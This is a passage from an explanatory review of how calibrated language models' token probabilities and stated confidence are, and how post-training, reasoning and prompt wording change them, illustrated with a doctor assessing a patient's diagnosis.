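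One approach was to ask a model for probabilities directly. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) gave a model five cases, 100 times each, and compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians. For possible pneumonia, the reference range was 25% to 42%, the model's median estimate was 72%, and the clinicians' was 80%. For breast cancer, the reference range was 0.2% to 0.3%, and the medians were 1% and 5%. In both cases the model was closer to the reference range than the clinicians but also overestimated, as it might if it had learned partly from what doctors write. Two cases can't establish that explanation, but they illustrate how a model's stated probability could be wrong because the text it learned from was wrong.

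Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, also tested token probabilities. They turned the hospital records of 660 patients into short texts listing vital signs and laboratory results, then asked two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or congestive heart failure. The possible answers were "A. Yes" and "B. No", and they computed the probability of disease with a softmax over the two answers' logits.

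The token probabilities predicted illness no better than chance. Their AUROC, the chance that an ill patient gets a higher number than a healthy one, averaged 49.9%. In the main setting, the probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. Asking the models for a percentage worked no better, with an average AUROC of 50.9%. Second-order prediction may be the right thing to ask for, but these two models couldn't do it.

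The models' activations contained some of the missing information. When Gao and colleagues trained a separate classifier on them, it predicted sepsis almost as well as a classifier trained on the original records. The activations encode the laboratory results in the prompt, and the classifier learned from the patients' real diagnoses which results indicate sepsis. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models themselves represented the diagnoses.

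These models are old and small by current standards, so the study is a poor guide to how well today's models diagnose. Token probabilities can also be more informative on other medical tasks. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found them promising for predicting which of a model's exam answers were right. An exam question has an answer that the model may have learned from text, and a low probability on the chosen option can indicate that it hasn't. Our patient's record doesn't settle whether the patient is ill, and even a model that had learned everything about such records would still have to output either "Yes" or "70%".

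## Allow for what post-training does to token probabilities

Developers usually train a base model first on example answers and then with rewards. Each stage changes what the probability of "Yes" means when a doctor asks about our patient, so the doctor needs to know which stages the model has been through.

### Base models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They labelled the options with letters and read the token probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic questions that they often got wrong. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

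The format mattered a lot. With letters, each option is a single token, so the model doesn't have to divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and the largest model chose that option too rarely. It could compare concrete options but was bad at identifying when all of them were wrong.

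OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted the same kind of calibration before and after post-training, on a subset of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark. The base model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was significantly less so. Developers seem to have stopped publishing such plots. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A doctor who uses a current commercial model will probably have to measure its calibration herself.

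### Calibration over meanings

Most questions don't come with lettered options. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one of these texts understates its confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore group answers by meaning. They ask a model each question 50 times at temperature 1, and a second language model shortens each reply to its answer and groups those that mean the same. For maths, a simple program extracts the final number instead. The semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

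It is surprising that base models are calibrated in this sense, because next-token training doesn't refer to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by extending the relabelling theorem of Błasiok and colleagues from single outputs to whole texts. Suppose a model's top answer gets 70% of the replies on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every text that expresses the top answer by about 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to total 1, would lower that answer's share to 60% and cut the log loss by about 0.02 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its log loss. If training has already made all the easy improvements, the model should be close to calibrated.

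But a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token before it has settled on any wording, so it needs some estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates could make the adjustment with only a small addition to its network. The model needs to estimate only what it will say, not which answer is right. They conjecture, but do not prove, that real training finds these adjustments.

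The conjecture makes three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reward training can break this calibration, because the model is no longer trained to minimise log loss. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because a model usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach before it starts.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on trivia and maths, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were underconfident.

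To test the mechanism more directly, they also gave Qwen2.5 base models a small set of extra weights and trained these to immediately output the distribution of the model's own final answers. The models that learned this easily were also the well-calibrated ones.

This partly answers Keeling and Street's complaint that nobody had described a mechanism by which answer frequencies would track credences. There is now a plausible mechanism by which a base model's answer frequencies track its accuracy. It requires an internal estimate of the probability that the model will say something, which isn't the same as a belief about the subject of the question, such as France.

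The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training text, and only if the answers in that text are what counts as right. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't be surprised by poor calibration on questions about popular misconceptions. If the answer is "Yes" for 88% of patients like ours in published case reports, the theory gives no reason to expect a probability of 70%.

### Training on example answers

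The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions. The loss is still log loss, so the model still learns a distribution. But as Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, it is now the distribution of answers that the developers chose for being helpful.

For patients like ours, a model trained on confirmed diagnoses would learn 0.7, and one trained on doctors' best guesses would learn 1, as before. A model trained on an equal mix of the two, with nothing in the prompt to tell them apart, learns 0.85, which is neither the rate of illness nor anyone's confidence.

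On trivia and maths, where the example answers are mostly correct, fine-tuning on them may do little harm to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models built on Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated.

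However, fine-tuning does harm on some measures. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far OLMo-2 models' probabilities were from a distribution they were supposed to sample from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance grew at each stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after training with rewards for correct answers. This tests whether a model can produce variety on demand, so it doesn't measure calibration about facts.

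### What a reward does to 0.7

In reward training, the model writes answers and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model trained on people's preferences or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model (or whichever model they started from). The objective is then

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$,

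where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the new one, $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible $\pi$ is

$\pi^*(y) = \dfrac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$,

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 for our patient, and the reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Ill and healthy patients can have this same record, so "Yes" has an average reward of 0.7 and "No" has 0.3. Training multiplies the odds of "Yes", which start at 7 to 3, by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is about 2.2, and the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.84. With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 55, and the probability rises to 0.99.

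With no penalty, the best probability of "Yes" is 1. The average reward then equals 1 minus the average absolute error discussed earlier, so rewarding correct answers has the same defect as that loss.

| True rate, and starting probability of "Yes" | Best value at $\beta = 0.5$ | Best value at $\beta = 0.1$ | Best value without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1 |
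| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99996 | 1 |

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' theorem, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets both kinds of reward the same way, but calls the second factor a pseudo-likelihood. That term is more careful, because the reward isn't new evidence about the patient. In our example, the record has already moved the starting model to 0.7. The average reward depends on the same 70%, so the final number in effect counts the record twice.

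When the reward depends on more than correctness, the number can move in the wrong direction. Suppose raters like reassurance and add 0.5 to the reward for "No". Then "No" earns 0.8 on average and "Yes" earns 0.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best probability of "Yes" falls to 0.46, although the evidence of illness is as strong as before. A doctor who took 0.46 for the model's credence would conclude that the model considered the patient slightly more likely to be healthy than ill.

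Some questions have several correct answers, such as a request to name one symptom of a disease. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with three correct answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As the penalty weight $\beta$ approaches 0, the best distribution keeps their proportions and approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. With no penalty, every division of the probability among the three earns the same reward, so training leaves the division undetermined.

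Real models can't match the ideal distribution exactly, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then pushes them towards a few safe answers. In his example, one candidate model is correct 93% of the time and stays close to the base model's proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second scores better on the training objective when the penalty weight $\beta$ is small enough.

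Some recent training recipes drop the penalty. Training then moves the probabilities towards 1, though in practice it stops before they all get there. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct maths answers. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became very confident in wrong answers too.

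### When the original number can be recovered

If the doctor knows the reward and $\beta$, and the model has reached the optimum, she can work backwards. When the reward is for correctness and the starting model was right about the rate $p$, the logit of the final number is

$\ln\dfrac{p}{1-p} + \dfrac{2p-1}{\beta}$.

This rises steadily with $p$, so each final number corresponds to only one rate. At $\beta = 0.5$, a final number of 0.84 implies a rate of 0.7. When $\beta$ is small, tiny departures from the optimum would noticeably change the rate we recover. At $\beta = 0.1$, for example, 0.99 implies a rate of 0.69 and 0.999 implies 0.78. With no penalty, patients with rates of 0.55 and 0.90 both end at 1, so the final number can't distinguish them.

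Few users know the reward anyway, so they usually recalibrate on labelled cases instead, as the clerk did for the young doctor. Kadavath and colleagues tried the simplest version of this on a model trained with human feedback. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. The formula suggests why that could work. At $\beta = 0.5$, dividing the logits by about 1.9 brings all three values in the table's second column back to within about 0.03 of the true rates. At $\beta = 0.1$, dividing them by about 5 does the same for the third column. Kadavath and colleagues still warned that more intensive reward training might cause distortions that a temperature can't remove.

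Later results have been mixed. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a DPO model had a calibration error of 0.195. Adjusting the temperature lowered it to 0.113, while further training to improve calibration lowered it to 0.024. Training only on the calibration error reduced it almost to zero, but accuracy dropped to 25% because the model was practically guessing.

Recalibration also can't add information that the original numbers lack. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) recalibrated the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated in its judgements of humour, using 1,000 labelled examples. The calibration error fell from 0.329 to 0.031, but the Brier score was still 0.235, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5.

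A correction that uses only the final number also fails when different patients' numbers reflect evidence and reward in different proportions. Suppose raters reward reassurance only when the patient seems anxious. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives 0.46 for both an anxious patient with a 70% chance of illness and a calm patient with a 49% chance. A recalibration curve assigns both patients the same corrected number, which is wrong for at least one of them. The labelled cases must also resemble the patients the doctor will see, and for some questions nobody has labels.

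If the base model is available, it can replace labels in correcting the post-trained model's calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) each describe a method that uses the base model's better calibration this way. These methods inherit the base model's errors, including its tendency to follow what people write.

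### Whose probability is the corrected one?

Suppose a post-trained model returns 0.95 for our patient and the hospital's correction turns it into 0.7. One could argue that 0.7 was the model's belief all along, and that reward training changed how the model expresses its confidence, much as some people say "definitely" when they are 70% sure. The correction would then undo that change. There is some evidence for this, since a single temperature corrected the probabilities on three evaluations, which suggests that post-training had distorted them without destroying the information they carried.

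The hospital fits its correction to patients' outcomes, so the young doctor who sincerely believes 0.95 would get the same correction as a colleague who believes 0.7 and exaggerates it to 0.95, provided 70 in 100 of each doctor's patients turned out to be ill. A good fit therefore can't show which doctor the model resembles. The corrected number is the observer's inference about the patient, with the model's output as evidence.

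Working backwards through the reward formula, if it succeeds, recovers the probability that the starting model gave to "Yes" before post-training, which may not be a belief either. The post-trained model may still represent that 0.7 somewhere in its activations, or training may have overwritten it.

Further training, like the calibration training that brought the error down to 0.024, changes the model itself, so the new number is at least the model's own output, with no adjustment afterward. But the training could have taught the model only to output better numbers, so we still don't know whether it has a matching credence.

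### Why answers look certain after reasoning

After a model has reasoned its way to an answer, it usually gives "Yes" a probability close to 0 or 1, even for a patient about whom its reasoning could have led to either answer.

The reason is simple arithmetic. For a record $x$ and a chain of reasoning $c$, the overall probability of "Yes" is

$P(\text{Yes} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid x, c)$.

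Suppose 70 in 100 chains conclude that the patient is ill, and "Yes" then has a probability of 0.99. The other 30 conclude that the patient is healthy, and "Yes" then has a probability of 0.01. The overall probability of "Yes" is about 0.70, but no single run shows it. The uncertainty was in which chain the model would write, and the doctor sees the probability only after the model has written one. Even a very unsure model should say "Yes" if it is asked whether the patient is ill after a text that ends "so the patient is ill".

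Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They tested it on models that take both images and text, from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3 families. In one example, a model reading a length from a picture reasoned its way to 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as its reasoning approached that answer.

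Reasoning generally made answer probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even where it made the models more accurate. The effect was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason than in one prompted to reason. Long reasoning chains didn't explain the effect, since longer chains came with lower confidence on average. But agreement among ten separate runs remained a reliable guide to which answers were right.

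A model's confidence in its answer can change suddenly as it reasons. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They tested the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. On maths problems, the largest jump in gpt-oss-20b's confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so most of the change came from a single sentence. The Gemma model often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

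After that sentence, gpt-oss-20b often wrote that it should check or reconsider its answer, but the probability of the answer hardly changed. Such phrases are poor evidence that a model is still unsure. When Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in the reasoning up to the jump, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers only after the jump. They had selected chains in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5, so the results don't show how often reasoning leaves a model undecided.

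Even the share of "Yes" answers over many runs may need recalibrating. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others. An answer that came up in 60 of 100 runs could therefore be far more than 60% likely to be right.

*CALIBER* (2026) separates two things the doctor might want to know: how likely the model is to get a question right, and whether the particular answer in front of her is right. She can estimate the first before seeing any answer. If 14 of 20 runs on a question with a known answer are correct, that chance is about 0.7. The probability of "Yes" at the end of one chain of reasoning is a poor measure of both, because it mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with that reasoning.

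## Compare the confidence a model states with its token probabilities

Suppose the doctor asks a language model whether our patient has the disease and how sure it is, and the reply is "Yes, 90%". She has two numbers, the 90% in the text and the probability the model gave to the word "Yes". They often differ, and researchers have argued for several years about which to trust.

### How a model comes to write "90%"

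A model writes its confidence one token at a time, like any other text. If each digit is a separate token, the digit "9" might have a probability of 0.6 after "Yes", "8" 0.2 and "7" 0.15. Once the software has picked "9", the model runs again to produce the second digit. This procedure doesn't force the stated confidence to match the probability the model computed for "Yes" a few tokens earlier.

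Training shapes the confidence a model states in at least two ways. People write "90%" and "95%" far more often than "87%", so a model that has learned to predict text will too. Post-training then favours replies that raters like or that contain correct answers, and a reply can do either even if its stated confidence is much too high.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, call a model honest if it can put everything it represents internally into words without misrepresenting any of it. They warn that a model could be calibrated without being honest in this sense if it imitated a well-calibrated person. Suppose a specialist says 70% about records like our patient's, and the model has learned to copy her. The model's 70% is a good forecast, but it expresses the specialist's credence rather than the model's.

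Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic because its strengths and weaknesses there are so unlike people's that imitating them would be difficult. After training on its success rates at addition and subtraction, GPT-3 stated moderately calibrated confidence on other kinds of problems. It might still have learned only a crude rule, such as "long numbers are hard", so they fitted a rule of that type separately for comparison. The rule did clearly worse than GPT-3 on multiplication and division, but its Brier score was almost the same on questions with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290). So GPT-3 probably wasn't copying people, but it may not have been reporting a credence either.

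*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence from a model's internals. It mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. The researchers copied the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer to the same place after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had no comparable effect. In another test, they blocked the model from attending to the question and answer while it wrote its rating, and this had no more effect than a control. Gemma seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it has written it, before any request for a rating, and to retrieve the result later.

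That evaluation is only weakly related to token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did. Its AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one) was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability.

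These results support the credence claim because they show that the stated number is caused by something inside the model that is specific to this answer. But producing a written rating is only a small part of what a credence does. The internal state might also represent how confident a well-informed writer would sound, in which case Lin and colleagues' warning applies to the state as well as to the number.

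### The older disagreement

Early comparisons of the two signals gave conflicting results. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2. Most of the companies behind these models hid token probabilities, so the paper estimated the probability of each answer from ten samples. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 for the sampled probability and only 0.024 for its stated confidence. Asking a model for several guesses first often improved the calibration of its stated confidence further.

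Llama 2's results were mixed. On trivia, its stated confidence had a lower calibration error than its token probabilities (0.071 versus 0.151) but a higher Brier score after a temperature correction (0.186 versus 0.156). The stated numbers were closer to the model's actual accuracy on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Miao Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found that token probabilities were generally more accurate than stated confidence. However, the researchers needed labelled questions from the same field to set the probability above which an answer counted as confident.

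All these models are old now, so the particular winners matter little. The more lasting problem is that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, and the early papers didn't all use the same text.

### The same answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this matters. They gave four sets of questions to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which makes 20 settings. In each setting, a model answered between 734 and 1,155 questions and stated the probability that each answer was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness fixed, and read the answer's token probabilities in three contexts:

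- Bare question: the user's message contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply begins with the answer.
- "Answer:" in the reply: the user's message contains only the question, and the reply begins with "Answer:".
- Full prompt: the user's message asks for a short best guess and the probability that it is correct, and the reply begins with "Guess:". This is the context in which the model originally produced the answer.

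The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer made of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

| Context | Average token score | Calibration error of the token score | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Full prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

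The stated confidence never changes, so its calibration error stays at 0.433 and its AUROC at 0.702. Someone who read the token score after the bare question would conclude that stated confidence is much better than the token score at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they would conclude the opposite if they used the full prompt.

Large changes in both directions mostly cancel out in the table's average calibration errors, so the averages look stable. The token score is usually too low after the bare question and always too high on average under the full prompt. If a model is right 70% of the time, a typical score of 0.732 is close to its accuracy and 0.149 is far too low. If it is right only 20% of the time, 0.149 is close and 0.732 is far too high.

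Kim and Kang therefore look at each setting separately and define the gap as the difference between the two signals' results on the same answers. The gap in calibration error averages 0.304 in size after the bare question, and switching to the full prompt changes it by 0.287. For AUROC, the gap is 0.145 and the change is 0.189. On each measure, the switch reverses which signal does better in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only reversals that the confidence intervals support. The change also appears in four larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but it is weaker in base models.

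### Which words in the prompt matter

The full prompt adds several things to the bare question, so Kim and Kang tested them by adding one at a time. Moving "Answer:" into the reply made little difference. Telling the model to give only a short guess raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. In one version of the test, adding the request for a probability at the end changed the level of the scores but hardly changed their ranking (AUROC fell by 0.002).

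The likely reason is that other wordings, such as "The capital of France is Paris", take probability from the bare answer "Paris". An instruction to be brief removes most of this effect, and the remaining variation depends more on which answer the model favours.

If this is right, the problem should shrink when every answer is a single letter, and it did when Kim and Kang turned two of the question sets into multiple choice. The gap in AUROC moved by only 0.043 on average, and the same signal always remained the better one. The calibration gap moved by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it moved by 0.343 on one set and 0.148 on the other. This is fairly good news for our doctor, whose question has a one-word answer, but she still has to check her own model because it could behave like Qwen3.5-9B.

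### How the stated number responds to a supplied answer

Stated confidence can also change with the name used for an answer. Kim and Kang put an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On trivia questions whose answer has several accepted names, the model gave the dataset's main name 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct.

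The models were also poor at spotting errors. They gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. They gave the correct answer less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same confidence in 46%. They did give low confidence, 0.183 on average, to obviously wrong answers taken from other questions.

On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, even though it wasn't told which was its own. This may be because the model finds its own answer more plausible, as we would expect if it believed that answer. Still, a hospital that uses a model to check a doctor's diagnosis can't assume that the model's confidence in that diagnosis can be read the same way as its confidence in its own.

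### Can either number be the model's belief?

Kim and Kang's experiment gives a reason not to read the token score as the model's degree of belief in its answer. An instruction to be brief raised the average score from 0.149 to 0.732, while the model's parameters, the questions and the answers stayed the same. Such an instruction isn't evidence about the capital of France, so it shouldn't change a degree of belief about what the capital is.

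A defender could say that only the context in which the model produced the answer counts, but Kim and Kang's reason for recommending that context doesn't make the number a credence. They recommend it when a system scores its own answers before deciding whether to give them, because it is the context in use, and they say that no context is neutral. That is a good reason to use the number as a forecast.

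The case against reading stated confidence as belief is weaker. Stated confidence changes with the name used for the answer, but so does people's confidence. A student may be sure that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and doubt that Samuel Clemens did, because she doesn't know that they are the same man. Some of the 0.114 could reflect such ignorance. Stated confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, but it could still express belief, since a model can believe falsehoods. If the number also depends on spelling, or on how familiar the model is with a string of words, it is at best a noisy report of a credence.

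A machine translation study makes it harder to treat a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities as measures of one belief. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, rate the words or tokens of their own translations from English into five other languages. The stated ratings identified the errors that human annotators had marked about as well as the token probabilities did, though neither did it very well. But the ratings and probabilities hardly agreed with each other. Their rank correlation was never above 0.19, where 1 would mean that they put the words in the same order. This is far lower than the correlation expected between two good measurements of the same belief.

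Part of the disagreement may have more ordinary explanations. A translator can choose between synonyms, so a word may have a low token probability without being wrong. Marashian and colleagues also asked for the ratings in a separate session, without telling the model that the translation was its own. Still, anyone who says that one of these signals is the model's belief needs a reason to dismiss the other, and their accuracy doesn't give one here.

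### Stated numbers clump together

The stated numbers in the translation study were all multiples of 0.1. Newer models round in a similar way. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

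| Model | Most common value | Share of reports with that value | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |

The stated number could still be a belief even if it is rounded, since doctors also say "90%" and "95%" and seldom "93%". The last column is more of a problem, because the model reported a confidence of 100 for those answers and one in five was wrong.

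The choice of scale makes a modest difference. Every model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On Dai and Wang's measure, where 1 is the ideal, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Models still favored round numbers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 73, so the pattern isn't just a response to familiar endpoints.

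A model that nearly always states high confidence can look well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on science questions and on questions about common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to the high confidence they stated. Gemma 3 12B, for example, got 89% of the science questions right and had a calibration error of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

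The same pattern appears in models that reason before they answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) took a large set of maths questions and sampled ten responses to each from three such models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also came with high stated confidence.

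A model's starting distribution of stated confidence, called a confidence prior, tends to survive later training that rewards calibrated confidence. Such training can only reward numbers the model writes, so a value it almost never writes gets almost no reinforcement. After this training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

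### Reading all the digits

A user who can see token probabilities doesn't have to rely on the one confidence value the model happened to state. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows a practical problem with relying on stated values. When Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative, it stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half the time it stated exactly 95%. A company that kept only the most confident answers could reach 97.9% accuracy by discarding 23.6% of all answers, but to get past 98% it would have to discard 39.7%, because the stated values allowed no threshold in between.

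Their remedy is to replace the written number with an average over the digits that the model might have written:

$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{first digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{second digit} = d)$.

In 2022, Lin and colleagues had used a simpler average over the five most likely tokens. The two-digit version gave the film reviews 630 different values instead of eight, and the company could exceed 98% by discarding 28.1% of the answers.

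The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. The second digit's probabilities depend on the first digit, and an ordinary interface shows them only for the first digit that the software picked. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable because the first digit matters much more.

Averaged over four classification tasks, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy as low-confidence answers drop out | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost relative to the answer alone |
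|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Average over digits | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Average of four written numbers | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |

The first column shows the accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over steps as the least confident are discarded. This average is often calculated by drawing straight lines between thresholds, which credits a method with choices that no user could make. Agreement among four sampled answers ranked first of five methods when calculated with straight lines, but last when calculated with steps.

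Averaging over the digits therefore gives finer distinctions without running the model again, but barely changes calibration. It also can't help much when nearly all the probability is on one digit. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) studied a model that had to rate its confidence with a digit, where 5 meant certain. When it should have been uncertain, the model expressed certainty 80% of the time with digits and 14% with words. Most of the probability was also on "5", so an average would have been nearly as overconfident as the written digit.

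### Choosing and reporting a signal

For our doctor, a sensible procedure is as follows:

1. Decide what the number is for. For a forecast, she can use whichever signal predicts diagnoses best. If she wants to know what the model believes, she should treat both signals as evidence and expect neither to settle the matter.
2. Turn every reply into a probability of illness. "Yes, 90%" becomes 0.9, but "No, 80%" becomes 0.2.
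3. Collect both signals on patients whose diagnoses she knows, with exactly the prompt that she will use in the clinic. Shen used 200 labelled questions for each task.
4. Compare how well the signals rank patients before comparing calibration. A correction that always moves higher numbers to higher numbers can repair their level, but it leaves the ranking as it was.
5. Fit a correction that can shift the numbers as well as stretch them. A temperature can't bring a number from above 0.5 to below it. One of Shen's models stated high confidence and was right on 22% of the misconception questions. The best temperature still left a calibration error of 0.283, while Platt scaling, which adds a shift, reduced it to 0.060.
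6. Write down how she measured everything.

Kim and Kang provide a checklist for the last step. The right-hand column gives the results from their experiments that justify including each item.

| Choice | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that produced the answer | Its full text, and how the software picked tokens | Under the full prompt, answers produced there scored 0.187 higher than answers from another prompt |
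| Answer scored | That both signals and the verdict refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead moved the calibration gap by 0.224 under the full prompt |
| Scoring context | All the text before the answer, and where the answer starts | The calibration gap moved by 0.287 |
| Combining tokens | Whether the score uses all the answer's tokens or only the first | The calibration gap moved by 0.054 to 0.060 |
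| Correctness rule | The rule and the answer format | Requiring an exact match moved the calibration gap by 0.181 after the bare question |
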